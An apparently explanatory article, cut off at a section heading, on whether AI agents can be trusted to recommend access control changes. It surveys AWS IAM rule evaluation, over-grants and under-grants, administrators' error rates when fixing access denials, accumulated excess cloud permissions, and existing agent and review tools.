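# Should AI agents be trusted to recommend access control changes?

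## What an access control change is and what an agent does when it recommends one

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or delete which data. Organisations manage it through policies, which are sets of rules that administrators write and edit as staff, software and projects change. AI agents now propose some of these edits after reviewing the existing rules or the log of recent requests. An agent might suggest giving a program access to a database, merging two overlapping rules, or removing a role that its holder no longer uses. Someone then has to decide how far to rely on the suggestion, since redoing the analysis by hand every time would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and approving everything would leave the decision to it.

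An access control change is any edit that alters which requests a system allows, such as adding a grant, removing a role, or rewriting a policy. Tidying a policy's text doesn't count if the system still allows exactly the same requests. Two policies with very different wording can allow the same requests, so the wording of a proposed change is a poor guide to its effect.

### How a system evaluates a rule

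Much of the research on this subject uses the policy language of Identity and Access Management (IAM), the permission service of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) breaks a rule in that language into five parts. The effect is either Allow or Deny. The principal is the person, program or service making the request, the action is the operation requested, and the resource is what the operation would be performed on. A condition can narrow the rule, for instance to requests from one network address or before a certain date. For example, a rule might allow the payroll program to read files in the salaries folder if the request comes from the office network.

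According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference*, the parts of a rule can come in any order, and the condition is optional. Rules often have no principal, because a policy attached to a user applies only to that user.

AWS denies every request by default, except those made by the root user, the login with full access to the whole account. AWS (2025) calls this default an implicit deny, and only a rule that allows the request can override it. But AWS first checks all the policies that apply to the request for a matching Deny rule. If it finds one (an explicit deny), it denies the request even if other rules allow it.

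A small policy in AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* produces both kinds of denial. One rule allows every IAM action whose name begins with "Get" or "List", and another denies every IAM action whose name ends with "Report". A principal with this policy can view permission settings. It can't create a new policy, because no rule allows that, and it can't fetch the organisation's access report, because the second rule forbids it even though the action's name begins with "Get". If an administrator wants to permit both, adding an Allow rule works for creating policies but not for fetching the report, because the explicit deny overrides it. An agent that answers every refusal with another Allow rule will sometimes propose a change that has no effect. If the administrator approves it, the grant will take effect if somebody later deletes the Deny.

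Real accounts also have several layers of policy. Users get permissions from their own policies and from the groups they belong to. An organisation can set limits for whole accounts, and an administrator can cap the permissions of a single user or role with what AWS calls a permissions boundary. These limits grant nothing by themselves, but they generally must also allow a request before it goes through. Resources can have their own policies too, such as a storage bucket's list of who may use it. AWS explains that, within one account, such a policy can be enough to give a user access when none of the user's own policies contains a matching Allow.

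Nobody can work out the effect of an access control change from only the document it edits. An agent might remove an Allow rule from a user's policy and leave the access fully in place, because the bucket's own permissions also grant it. The information an agent has when it makes a recommendation therefore matters a good deal, however well it reasons.

### Over-grants and under-grants

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, treat a policy as the set of requests it allows. Call that set *G*, for granted, and let *N* be the set of requests that the work needs. Two kinds of error follow directly:

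- The over-grant is *G* minus *N*: access that the policy allows but the work does not need.
- The under-grant is *N* minus *G*: access that the work needs but the policy denies.

Least privilege is the rule that each principal holds only the access its work needs, so the over-grant must be empty. A policy that allows nothing meets this rule, so any measurement must also include the under-grant. A policy is right when both sets are empty, that is, when *G* equals *N*.

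People complain about an under-grant because it stops their work, but an over-grant can go unnoticed until somebody misuses it. Given this imbalance, it makes sense that administrators often grant everything in a service first, so that nothing breaks, and then narrow the grant step by step, though nothing forces them to do the narrowing. Hall and colleagues describe this workaround as common but risky.

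*N* is also harder to determine than *G*. An agent or administrator can calculate *G* from the policies, though the calculation may be tedious. Hardly anyone writes *N* down, so they have to estimate it from a plain-language description of the job, a list of requests that must succeed and requests that must fail, or the source code of the program that needs the access. They can also use logs, but these show only what access a principal has used and may miss a job that runs once a year. An agent can therefore misjudge what the work needs, or judge it correctly but write a rule that allows something else. A program can catch the second mistake by comparing the rule with the stated need, but it can't catch the first if the stated need is itself wrong.

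The same arithmetic compares any two policies. Take policy A and policy B, and ask whether A allows any request that B does not, and then whether B allows any that A does not. Vatsa and colleagues set out the four possible outcomes:

- Neither allows anything extra. The policies are equivalent.
- Only A allows something extra. A is strictly more permissive.
- Only B allows something extra. B is strictly more permissive.
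- Each allows something that the other denies. The policies are incomparable.

When an agent recommends a policy change, a reviewer can use a constraint solver to compare the policies before and after the change without trying every request in turn. If the new policy is strictly less permissive, the change can't have created any over-grant, so the reviewer only has to check whether it removes access people need. If the new policy is strictly more permissive, the reviewer only has to check whether it grants too much. If the two policies are incomparable, the change adds some access and removes some, so the reviewer has to check for both errors. This can easily happen in a rewrite described as a clean-up.

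### One example, narrowed step by step

AWS's file storage service, S3, stores files as objects in containers called buckets. Suppose a program that produces a monthly summary needs only to read the current objects in one bucket, `reports`. A developer in a hurry gives it the action `s3:*` on the resource `*`.

The asterisk is a wildcard, a symbol that makes one rule cover many actions or resources. It stands for any string of characters, while a question mark stands for any single character. An asterisk alone in the action field covers every action in every AWS service, `s3:*` covers every action in S3, and `dynamodb:Get*` covers only actions in the DynamoDB database service that begin with "Get".

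*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of permissions in small cloud programs, counts 106 actions under `s3:*`. The summary program needs only `s3:GetObject`, so the other 105 are excess. They include deleting buckets and replacing a bucket's own policy, which an intruder who took over the program could use to let other people in. The count depends on the list used. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* has about 180 entries, which would put the excess nearer 179. Wildcards also cover any actions AWS adds later, so *G* can grow without anybody making a change.

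The obvious repair is to replace `s3:*` with `s3:GetObject`. This removes the excess actions, but the rule still allows a very large number of unneeded requests, because the resource is still `*` and the program can read every bucket in the account. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that those buckets may hold credentials, application secrets and customers' personal data. A count of excess actions is convenient and gives a fair idea of scale, but it leaves out the excess access to buckets, and a reviewer who looks only at the action line of a proposed rule will miss it.

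The agent also has to narrow the resource the rule covers, and a small mistake can make the rule too narrow. In AWS's notation, `arn:aws:s3:::reports` names the bucket, and `arn:aws:s3:::reports/*` names the objects inside it. Because `s3:GetObject` reads objects, a rule that allows it only on the bucket's name looks tighter but matches none of the requests the program makes.

| Action | Resource | Over-grant | Under-grant |
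|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:*` | `*` | 105 other actions, plus reading from every other bucket | None |
| `s3:GetObject` | `*` | Reading from every other bucket | None |
| `s3:GetObject` | `arn:aws:s3:::reports` | None | Every read the program needs |
| `s3:GetObject` | `arn:aws:s3:::reports/*` | None | None |

The last rule still contains a wildcard, and it's correct. A check that simply rejected every asterisk would reject the right answer.

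Even this rule is right only for the job as described. If the program also has to fetch an older version of a file by its version number, it needs a separate action, `s3:GetObjectVersion`, and the last rule in the table now under-grants. The second rule is worse because it allows reads from buckets the program doesn't need and denies the older versions it does need, which makes it incomparable with the policy the work calls for. Only *N* differs between the two cases, so an agent that nobody told about the older versions could not discover the need for them from the policy.

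### Roles, groups and sign-in rules

Many changes alter access without directly editing a rule like this. A role is a bundle of permissions, and assigning it to a person or program grants all of them at once. A group is a set of users who share the same policies, so adding someone to it gives them the group's access. Conditional access rules set conditions for signing in, such as a second proof of identity or a company-managed device.

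The two errors also apply fairly well to sign-in rules. Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent reviews these rules in the company's Entra identity service. Its documentation warns that policies with too many exceptions leave gaps in coverage, which are over-grants, and that policies with no exceptions can lock people out, which is an under-grant.

### How much the agent does

Products sold as access agents differ in how much they do before a person decides. An agent may advise only, draft a change for approval, or apply the change itself.

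Microsoft's Access Review Agent advises reviewers during access reviews, which are periodic checks in which managers or owners confirm or revoke people's existing access. According to Microsoft, the agent gathers information about each open review and saves a recommendation with its reasons. The reviewer then decides in a chat, and the system submits the decision under the reviewer's identity.

The Conditional Access optimization agent goes further and drafts changes. Every 24 hours by default, it looks for new users and applications that existing policies don't cover, and for pairs of policies it could combine. Each run covers up to 300 users, 150 applications and four pairs of similar policies. The agent can propose merging two policies that differ by as many as two conditions or controls, so the merged policy may not be equivalent to the pair it replaces. An administrator can apply a suggestion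 with one click, and Microsoft says the agent doesn't change existing policies without explicit approval. AWS has a drafting tool for developers, IAM Policy Autopilot. When a program under test is denied access, an AI coding assistant calls the tool to analyse the denial and propose a fix. AWS says the tool updates the permissions once the developer has reviewed and approved the change.

The most autonomous agents make access changes themselves. FinWave Japan's *SailPoint、自律型アイデンティティセキュリティとIdentityIQ 9.0を発表* (2026) covers tools that SailPoint, an identity security company, announced in October 2026. The tools offer fixes ranging from one-click actions, such as revoking a permission or disabling an identity, to fully automated policy enforcement.

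In practice, the lines between advising, drafting and applying changes are less clear. Microsoft's drafting agent can by default create a new policy without asking first, but it creates the policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without enforcing it. The policy is still a draft because it doesn't change the outcome of any request. The agent can also file its suggestion as a ticket in ServiceNow, a system for managing IT work, and make the change automatically once someone approves the ticket. A person has still approved the change, though perhaps after reading only the ticket's summary and not the policy. An agent is recommending if it inspects policies, logs or requests and proposes changes that someone with authority over the access must approve before they affect any request. The question of trust in recommendations concerns agents that advise or draft.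 An agent that applies its own changes raises a different question, because no one reviews its mistakes before they reach the live system.

Trusting an agent to recommend access control changes should mean having measured that people leave smaller over-grants and under-grants with its advice than without it. It can't sensibly mean believing that the agent makes no errors, since administrators working alone make plenty. The result may differ between removing a role that nobody has used for a year and writing a new policy for a payment system, so the comparison should specify the kind of change. It should also specify the guardrails, meaning the simulations, automated checks and second reviewers between the suggestion and the live system. An agent whose drafts often grant too much could be serviceable if a check reliably catches excess access, but it could do real damage if the only safeguard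 is approval by a tired administrator.

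## Errors people make when they change permissions

To judge an agent's mistakes, an organisation needs to know how often people make the same ones without it. The research doesn't provide a general error rate for access control changes. Most of it covers one situation, in which a system refuses a legitimate request and an administrator has to change the settings to allow it. This case is useful because the administrator must decide quickly how much access to add, but it leaves out a lot of ordinary work, such as setting up a new employee or removing an old role.

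### How often a fix grants too much

In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied access-denied problems that administrators had discussed in public. In 38.1% of them, the administrator's fix was an insecure change that granted too much access, a figure that later papers keep citing. That percentage is reported in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023), which describes the sources as administrators' forums and mailing lists. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) puts the sample at 486 cases, some of them from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. If the percentage covers the whole sample, it represents about 185 cases.

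Xu and colleagues define a correct resolution as one that permits only the expected access and still blocks everything else. By this definition, an administrator who restores one user's access by opening a file to everybody has failed. Shen and colleagues report that many of the incorrect fixes did roughly this by switching off a whole area of protection, so the 38.1% includes some very large over-grants.

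The definition is harder to apply from outside the organisation. Someone reading a forum thread has only the poster's account of what the work needed. A change that looks reckless might have been harmless on a test machine, or the poster might have tightened the permissions the next day without telling anyone.

The sample also leans towards hard cases. Busch and colleagues, who worked with similar material, point out that people tend to post a question only after failing to find a solution, so problems they solve alone don't appear. Anyone can sign up, and some posters are beginners. Both facts probably make the error rate higher than a professional team's would be across all the denials it handles. Every case starts with a denial, so the sample can't show how often people grant too much access when nothing has gone wrong, or how often they remove access that somebody needs. The 38.1% is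 the error rate for difficult, publicly discussed denials up to 2017, not for permission changes in general.

Two controlled tests from 2023 found roughly similar rates. In one, administrators working with ordinary log messages made insecure fixes in 28% of tasks. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes the other, in which unaided participants did so 44% of the time. Newer work hasn't really updated these numbers. Busch and colleagues analysed 316 Stack Exchange posts about securing systems, written between June 2017 and June 2023, and found access control among the most challenging areas, but they studied what people asked and why, not how many of the eventual fixes were safe.

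### How a complaint becomes an over-grant

Xu and colleagues traced many of the bad fixes to trial and error, and argued that administrators resort to it largely because the software gives them too little information about the denial.

*Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022) gives three causes of bad permission fixes. People are under time pressure because a user who can't work has complained, they misunderstand who ought to have access, or they don't examine a change any further once the blocked request goes through.

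The administrator then has to find out whose request the system denied, what operation it was, and what data it concerned. When somebody opens a page in a web application, for example, the application usually queries its database under its own account, so if the database refuses the query, giving that person more access won't help. *Scenario: Access-Denied Assistance*, in Microsoft's documentation for Windows file servers, acknowledges that administrators often lack the context to troubleshoot a denial.

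The log is the obvious place to look, and it often doesn't help much. Shen and colleagues examined the source code of five widely used server programs, among them the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database. They found the points where each program refuses access and checked what it writes to its log there. Under default settings, the programs wrote nothing at between 14.1% and 64.7% of those points, depending on the program. Many of the messages that did exist were incomplete:

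| Missing from the log message | Lowest share among the five programs | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | 37.5% | 100% |
| What operation it was | 0% | 64.7% |
| What data or file it concerned | 0% | 75.4% |

When PostgreSQL denies permission for a table, for instance, its error message often names the table but not which of PostgreSQL's 12 privileges was missing. Apache can refuse a request because of its method, the sender's network address or a setting in the server's environment, but it records the same generic error for all three, so an administrator can't tell from the error which rule to change.

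When the log doesn't show why access was denied, the administrator guesses which setting to change. Shen and colleagues describe a real case in which a user couldn't download a file from a file server, and the log recorded only that the server had denied permission. The cause was a setting that blocks files whose names match a certain pattern. The administrator tried several other changes first, and some of them opened the server to more people.

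When administrators guess at a fix, they usually test it by asking the user to try again. This shows whether the change allows the blocked request, but not whether it allows too much else. The smallest repair would add only that request to what the policy already allows, but any broader change that includes it also passes the test. An administrator who tries wider and wider grants will stop at the first one that works, so the amount of excess access depends on how much each attempt widened the grant. A failed attempt may also allow other requests, and it stays in force unless the administrator remembers to undo it.

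Users who lack access stop complaining once they can work again, even if they were given more access than they needed. *Multiview* (Shen and colleagues) and *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation* (Xiang, 2021) both describe how easily this excess access goes unnoticed. People therefore learn from experience to avoid granting too little access much better than they learn to avoid granting too much.

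Counting the complaints that follow an agent's recommendations is also a poor way to judge it, because an agent that recommended giving everyone access to everything would get the best possible score.

### What a better message changes

Developers could have logged much of the missing information with little extra work. In 70.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the program, Shen and colleagues found the relevant details in the same function as the code that checked the request. They built a tool, SecLog, that searches a program's source code for denials with missing or vague messages and identifies the details to add. Across ten programs, it added 380 log messages and improved 550. The researchers submitted 114 of these changes to the programs' developers, who had accepted 70 by the time of publication.

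The researchers then tested whether better log messages lead to safer fixes. They recruited 32 professionals through mailing lists, Slack and Reddit, and randomly assigned 16 to work with the original messages and 16 with the improved ones. Everyone had 30 minutes for each of the same six problems, which were drawn from real cases on forums. Three involved vsftpd, a file transfer server, and three involved PostgreSQL. Participants also had time to read a guide and solve a practice problem for each program. The researchers counted a fix as insecure if it gave the blocked user, or anyone else, more access than the task required.

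The group with the original messages made 27 insecure fixes in 96 tasks, or 28%. The group with the improved messages made one. The six problems differed a good deal:

| Cause of the denial | Insecure fixes with original messages (of 16) | Insecure fixes with improved messages (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| File server: mistyped pattern in the list of blocked file names | 1 | 0 |
| File server: a user's settings file had the wrong owner | 6 | 0 |
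| File server: another program was using the network port | 0 | 0 |
| Database: missing privileges on a table and on the schema that contains it | 8 | 0 |
| Database: missing privilege to run a function | 4 | 1 |
| Database: missing privilege to link one table to another | 8 | 0 |

The last problem shows the trial and error clearly. The user lacked REFERENCES, a fairly uncommon privilege that the original message didn't name. Some participants tried granting other privileges more or less at random, then granted ALL when that failed. Half the group ended up granting ALL, which covers every privilege on the table, including the right to delete its data.

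In the second problem, the original message correctly reported that the settings file had the wrong owner but did not give the file's location. Nine of the 16 participants ran out of time and six made insecure fixes, so as few as one may have solved it safely. Four of the six removed the option that applied each user's settings, which cancelled those settings for everybody.

About a fifth of the tasks in this group went unfinished. If none of the insecure fixes came from people who ran out of time, about a third of the completed fixes were insecure, which is close to the 38.1% that Xu and colleagues found by a different method. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 96 tasks came from only 16 people and the rate for single problems ranged from zero to half. A different choice of problems could easily have produced an overall rate of 10% or 45%. It is also unclear whether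 the laboratory setting raised or lowered the rate, since participants faced no pressure from an angry colleague but also had no real data to protect.

The comparison between the groups is more convincing than either rate alone, because only the messages differed. In interviews afterwards, participants who had granted ALL said they would have granted only the necessary privilege if they had seen the improved message. Hindsight may have influenced their answers, but the other group's results support them. Most of these errors seem to have come from not knowing what was missing, and relatively few from not caring.

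An agent that investigates a denial might prevent many over-grants just by reporting who requested what and which rule blocked it. The improved log messages did this without AI. A trial that compares administrators who have an agent with administrators who have only a vague error message couldn't separate the effect of the agent's judgement from the effect of better information, so both groups should get the same diagnostic information. For an organisation with poor logs, fixing them may be the cheaper first step.

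### The advice people already use

Administrators who are stuck usually search for the error message and read what strangers suggested to someone with a similar problem. Some of those suggestions are very bad. *Multiview* cites an Apache denial for which the answer with the most votes was to turn off Apache's access control completely. Votes have the same weakness as the administrator's own test, because voters know that the error went away but may not know what else the change allowed.

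A web server also commonly fails to reach a page because it lacks permission to pass through one of the folders above it. The narrow fix is to give the server's account that permission on that folder. Forum answers often recommend a command that lets every user on the machine read, change and run everything from the home directory down.

Clear error messages don't fully protect people from unsafe advice online. Shen describes three test participants who saw a correct log message about a permission missing somewhere along the path to the file. They searched for the message online and copied forum commands that opened all the related folders to every user on the system. A security expert judged the result unsafe. The participants knew what kind of permission was missing, but they relied on the forum for how broadly to grant it.

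The largest review of such forums is *Mapping the Cloud* (2026), by Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues. They collected 251,904 Stack Overflow posts about security and privacy in cloud services from August 2008 to March 2024. They used software to sort the posts into topics, then read and classified a sample of 625. They identified seven kinds of cloud work, from building web applications to automating deployments, and five kinds of configuration problem. Authentication and access control was the most common problem and appeared in all seven kinds of work.

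Many of those who asked got little help. About 23% of the posts had no answer, and only 38.1% had one that the asker had accepted. (The match with the 2017 error rate is a coincidence.) The share without an answer was higher in Busch and colleagues' smaller collection, at 122 of 316 posts as of June 2023.

Hashmi and colleagues also reviewed accepted answers. Some offer code changes or explain a setting, some point to a different cloud service or tool, and many link to official documentation. The researchers didn't measure how many answers granted too much access, so their review can't provide an error rate for forum advice. They do describe a case where the advice worked well. An operator had copied a permission policy from the provider's own examples and still couldn't open a storage bucket. The accepted answer explained that the policy was fine but the operator had attached it to the wrong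 role. Widening the policy in response to the denial would have added access to the wrong role and left the right one blocked.

The Apache answer and the storage answer differ mainly in how well the person answering understood the system. Forum contributors see only the details the poster included. An agent that can read the actual policies and roles has an advantage, at least in principle.

Hashmi and colleagues link a drop in forum posts in 2023 and 2024 to operators asking chatbots such as ChatGPT instead. Chatbots still draw partly on forum advice, and can repeat its errors, because language models learn from Stack Overflow posts. Older tools that recommended fixes based on past ones had the same problem. According to Shen and colleagues in *Multiview*, one of them proposed resolving a denial by granting full privileges to every user in the system. In a summary of the cloud review, *Mapping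 Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations*, Hashmi calls for assistants that know the operator's own configuration and for training data that leaves out erroneous advice.

An organization should therefore compare an agent with whoever would otherwise make the change. For a bank with a specialist permissions team, that is the team. At a small company, a developer who fixes permissions between other jobs is more likely to rely on a search result or a general chatbot's answer, so an agent could make a fair number of mistakes and still be an improvement.

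## Excess access that builds up over time

When a fix grants too much access, the excess stays in the policy until somebody removes it. Later mistakes add to it, and so do ordinary events such as an employee moving to another department. An agent that recommends removals works on whatever has built up over the years. The 38.1% error rate for difficult fixes is little help in estimating that amount, so researchers have to examine the policies themselves.

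### Permissions that programs hold but don't need

Yeboah-Duako and Datta did this for 789 applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, whenever something triggers them. A shop's application might have one function that saves an order and another that emails the customer. They collected the applications, which contain 1,293 functions in total, from the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2025, keeping only projects with at least ten stars from users.

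To measure the excess, they had to estimate *N*, the access that each function's work needs. Their program, PrivLess, derives it from the source code in five steps:

1. It reads the application's configuration file to find the functions and the permissions the developer gave them.
2. It traces all the code that each function can reach and lists the requests this code makes to AWS services.
3. It looks up each request, including details such as a file's version number, in a table of required permissions, which the researchers compiled from AWS's documentation and programming libraries.
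4. It corrects the estimate against the developer's policy. First it drops any permission the developer never granted. Then it adds back some granted permissions that the code analysis may have missed, but only for services the function already uses, and only if no other function in the application visibly uses the same permission. A function that only reads data can't regain a permission to write it.
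5. It counts whatever is left in the developer's policy as excess.

The fourth step assumes that every application already works, so the study can't find applications with too few permissions. It also treats some permissions as needed even though no code appears to use them.

By this measure, 376 of the applications (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The true share with excess permissions is probably higher, because the 376 include only 109 of the 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions. Most of the other 75 had a wildcard covering at least a whole service, and hardly any program needs every action in a service.

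The averages show a much larger excess than the medians. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, of which PrivLess found 1,896 necessary, or about 680 granted per application and 2.4 needed. In their introduction, Yeboah-Duako and Datta give different averages, 418.75 granted and 1.55 required, which don't match their detailed results. In both cases, the average number granted is at least 270 times the average number needed.

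### Why a few wildcards dominate the averages

PrivLess counts a wildcard as every action it covers, and counts those actions again for each function that shares the policy. One application in the study, a site for sharing code snippets, has ten functions under a single policy that lists six database actions, `s3:*` for file storage and `rekognition:*` for image recognition. The researchers list 229 actions under the first wildcard and 76 under the second, so each function holds 311 permissions. The application holds 3,110 in total but needs eight distinct permissions.

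A fairly small group of applications like this accounts for nearly all the permissions in the study:

| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Share of all permissions granted | Share of applications with excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a wildcard in the actions | 184 | 2,878 | 98% | 59.2% |
| Without one | 605 | 15 | 2% | 44.1% |

An agent could remove almost all the excess permissions by narrowing only the wildcards in the first group. It would score close to perfect by permission count, but it would not help 267 of the 376 applications with excess, which are in the second group.

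The averages also depend on how many functions share a policy. In 699 of the applications, one policy covered every function, so each function received all the access that any of them needed. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that these shared policies granted 95.94 times what the work needed, compared with 3.60 times for policies written per function. Only 52 applications used only per-function policies, and developers who write them may be more careful in other ways, so the policy's scope may not explain the whole difference.

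Some of the reported excess comes from how permissions are counted. In a photo-management application, 18 functions each have the same 29 permissions, for a total of 522 grants. PrivLess found seven of the 29 permissions unnecessary and reports a reduction from 522 to 22, or 95.8%. But the proposed policy still gives the remaining 22 permissions to all 18 functions, for a total of 396 grants. Counted the same way before and after, the reduction is 24%.

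Counting permissions also treats them all as equally dangerous. Privilege-escalation rights let their holder obtain further access, for example by taking on a more powerful role, so one of them can matter more than a hundred permissions to list things. The researchers report that 18.8% of applications had such rights without needing them, but their underlying count is 93 of 789 applications, or 11.8%. Since 19 applications did need rights of this kind, at least 74 (9.4%) had them with no need for any. The classification is rough because it relies on keywords in the permissions' names. Another 12 applications held permissions they did not need that could help an intruder hide, such as deleting logs.

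### What source code can't settle

Public code on GitHub includes tutorials and demonstrations, whose developers have little reason to write tight policies. A company's live systems could have tighter policies than this sample, or looser ones if many people have edited them over the years. The sample also leaves out developers who manage permissions somewhere else. Of 2,244 AWS applications in languages PrivLess can read, only 886 defined a policy in their own files.

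Code analysis can miss requests that a program makes indirectly. PrivLess couldn't follow how the photo application's sign-in code passes around its connections to AWS. This did no harm because the policy granted no sign-in permissions, but an agent relying on the same analysis could easily recommend removing something a program needs. Only a developer or a test run can determine whether the program needs the access in such cases. The researchers emailed the owners of their five case-study applications in June 2026 and had received no reply when they wrote up the results.

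The study's excess counts also don't account for resources, although 630 of the 789 applications used a wildcard to specify them, and 354 of those allowed the listed actions on any resource.

### How the excess gets there

Copied templates are one source of excess access. In a case study from the same paper, a standard starter project for a web application has five functions that create, list, fetch, update and delete records. Each function needs one database action, but the template grants six to each. The function that lists records can therefore also delete them, and every developer who starts from the template without editing the policy inherits these permissions.

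Other permissions are for work that the program doesn't do. The photo application's seven unnecessary permissions are for face recognition, and none of its code uses them. In a restaurant-ordering application, 517 of the 570 grants come from `codedeploy:*`, a wildcard for the service that installs new versions of software. The tools that install the application may need this wildcard, but the application's functions don't.

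Providers can also make a policy out of date without anyone editing it. They add actions that an existing wildcard will cover, and they sometimes split a broad permission into narrower ones. A policy that still has the broad permission then grants more access than it needs to. That excess existed before the split, but administrators had no way to remove it.

Many organisations rely on managed policies, which the provider writes and updates for common tasks. This saves work, but it also lets the provider change the access those policies grant. On 21 December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to the policy that its automated support systems use. According to AWS (2021), the permission stayed for about eight and a half hours, and the support systems could not use it. Customers had edited nothing, so a check that runs only when an administrator changes a policy would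 have missed the change. AWS still revises this policy, and its change log dates the latest update to December 2025. An agent's clean-up can therefore go out of date and need repeating.

### Finding excess by comparing colleagues

People mostly accumulate access by changing jobs. A new manager asks for the access the new job needs, and often nobody asks to remove what the old one needed. *Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg, 2010) cites a source describing a business group of 3,000 people that went through 1,000 organisational changes in a few months. That source also found that in four large financial organisations, between 50% and 90% of employees had more access than their roles entitled them to.

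The organisations that Das and colleagues studied had no written statement of who should have access to what. Their system, Baaz, looked for people whose access differed slightly from their colleagues'. It compared one system's access lists with another record of who works together, such as email lists. If everybody in human resources and one person from facilities could open a folder, Baaz suggested that the person from facilities might not need access. It also suggested granting access that somebody seemed to lack. An administrator decided on each suggestion, so Baaz did much the same job as an AI agent that recommends access changes, but without a language model.

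The researchers ran Baaz on a file server in their own organisation from August 2009. Its first report identified ten over-grants, which together gave seven people access to 1,639 of the server's 105,682 folders. The administrator considered all ten serious enough to fix immediately. Baaz also found eight under-grants, affecting six people.

Most of these errors came from people changing jobs or joining the organisation. In one case, the administrator had applied a rule change only to employees who joined afterwards, so longer-serving staff kept the wider access. In another, somebody had misspelt a name and given an unrelated employee access to the folder.

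Das and colleagues also tried Baaz on a server of shared web pages and on a set of email lists. Across the three systems, which belonged to two organisations, the suggestions varied a lot in quality:

| System checked | Correct suggestions to remove access | Correct suggestions to add access |
|---|---|---|
| File server | 10 of 11 | 8 of 8 |
| Shared web pages | 3 of 7 | 4 of 9 |
| Email lists | 6 of 18 | 6 of 33 |

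Of the 36 suggested removals, 19 were correct, five concerned deliberate exceptions, such as letting somebody keep old files during a handover, and 12 were wrong. An administrator who accepted them all would have removed needed access almost as often as excess access. The results were worst for email lists, which Baaz compared with formal reporting lines. Those were a poor guide to what people needed, because people often have good reasons to be on a list outside their own manager's team.

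Baaz could also compare people within a single system, without any outside record. On the file server, this method found seven of the ten over-grants, but all nine of its suggestions to add access were wrong.

To find out what Baaz had missed, the researchers spent two days asking the owners of 276 folders who should have access. They found four more over-grants and one more under-grant. Two of these errors involved an email list that Baaz had no permission to read. The other three involved groups too small to have a clear majority to compare anyone with.

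These numbers are small and come from old systems, but any agent that judges access by comparing colleagues will miss excess access shared by a whole department, because nobody stands out. To find it, the agent also needs independent evidence of what the work requires.

Excess access can also remain long after it is found. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, reports that organisations' suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings about weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts, compared with about a month for missing or faulty second sign-in checks. The eight-month figure combines passwords with permissions, so the delay for permissions alone could be shorter or longer. Verizon's explanation is that cloud permissions are now so detailed that people can hardly make informed least-privilege decisions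 in the time they have. A good recommending agent could help people make these decisions.

### What breach and flaw statistics measure

The usual breach statistics don't show how many breaches over-grants cause. Verizon's latest data cover more than 22,000 breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Staff mistakes caused about 8% of them (1,750 breaches). This category includes sending data to the wrong person, losing a device, and putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. Only the last is clearly an access control error. In another 766 breaches, about 3%, insiders misused access they had, most often for convenience, as when an employee emails company files home to keep working. These insiders may have had only the access their jobs required.

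Over-grants often matter in breaches that begin some other way. An intruder who steals a password can reach whatever its owner can reach, so excess access makes the breach larger, but the breach appears in statistics about initial access as a stolen password. Yeboah-Duako and Datta give the example of the bank Capital One, where an intruder took over one program whose wildcard resources exposed more than 700 storage buckets. Verizon also notes that many of the widely reported supplier incidents of 2025 resulted from weak sign-in or a failure to enforce least privilege, but it gives no number for either. Verizon counts a breach only when somebody confirms that data reached an unauthorised party, so its count leaves out every over-grant that nobody has exploited or noticed.

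People also cite *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list from the software security non-profit OWASP that draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP ranks "broken access control" first and says that, on average, 3.73% of tested applications had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in that category.

Most of these weaknesses are flaws in an application's code. One example from CPO Magazine is guessing the number that identifies somebody else's record. A customer of an online shop might open order 1001, change the number in the web address to 1002, and see a stranger's order because the programmer forgot to check whose order it was. The shop's program needs permission to read all the orders, so neither an administrator nor an agent that recommends access control changes could fix this by tightening the program's policy. OWASP's second category, "security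 misconfiguration", is closer to administrators' work and affected 3.00% of tested applications, but it covers configuration errors of every kind.

The 3.73% figure is also hard to interpret, because Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes OWASP as finding some form of broken access control in 100% of tested applications. Both figures could be right if 3.73% is the average rate for each of the 40 weaknesses, which would come to about 1.5 weaknesses per application. But if 3.73% is the share of applications with any of the 40, as OWASP's wording suggests, the figures contradict each other.

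### Four denominators

Even rates that concern over-grants can differ widely within one organisation. Suppose it has ten policies. Nine of them grant ten permissions each, all needed. The tenth uses a wildcard to grant 910 permissions, but only ten are needed. Then 10% of the policies are too broad, but 90% of the permissions (900 of 1,000) are excess. If the wildcard came from one bad edit among 50, the error rate per change is 2%, and if nobody has exploited it, it has caused 0% of breaches. The average of these four rates is about 25%, but that average doesn't measure anything in the organisation.

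A comparison between an agent and the people it advises therefore has to use the same denominator for both.

| Counted per | Example | What the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 38.1% of publicly discussed fixes for denials granted too much | Excess that appears without an edit, such as after a job change |
| Policy (here, all of an application's policies together) | 47.7% of 789 Lambda applications had excess permissions | The size of each excess |
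| Entitlement (one permission held by one principal) | 99.65% of the permissions granted to those applications were excess | How many policies contain the excess, and how dangerous it is |
| Breach | About 8% of breaches came from staff mistakes of all kinds | Over-grants that led to no confirmed breach |

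## How accurate models are when they write or judge permissions

Tests of AI models have the same problem with denominators. A researcher can count the requests that a model's policy decides correctly, the checks it passes, or the policies with no mistakes, and the same answers can look good on the first count and poor on the last. The models in these tests worked alone. A Microsoft trial measured something different, because administrators worked with an agent and could reject its advice.

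### A test of two frontier models

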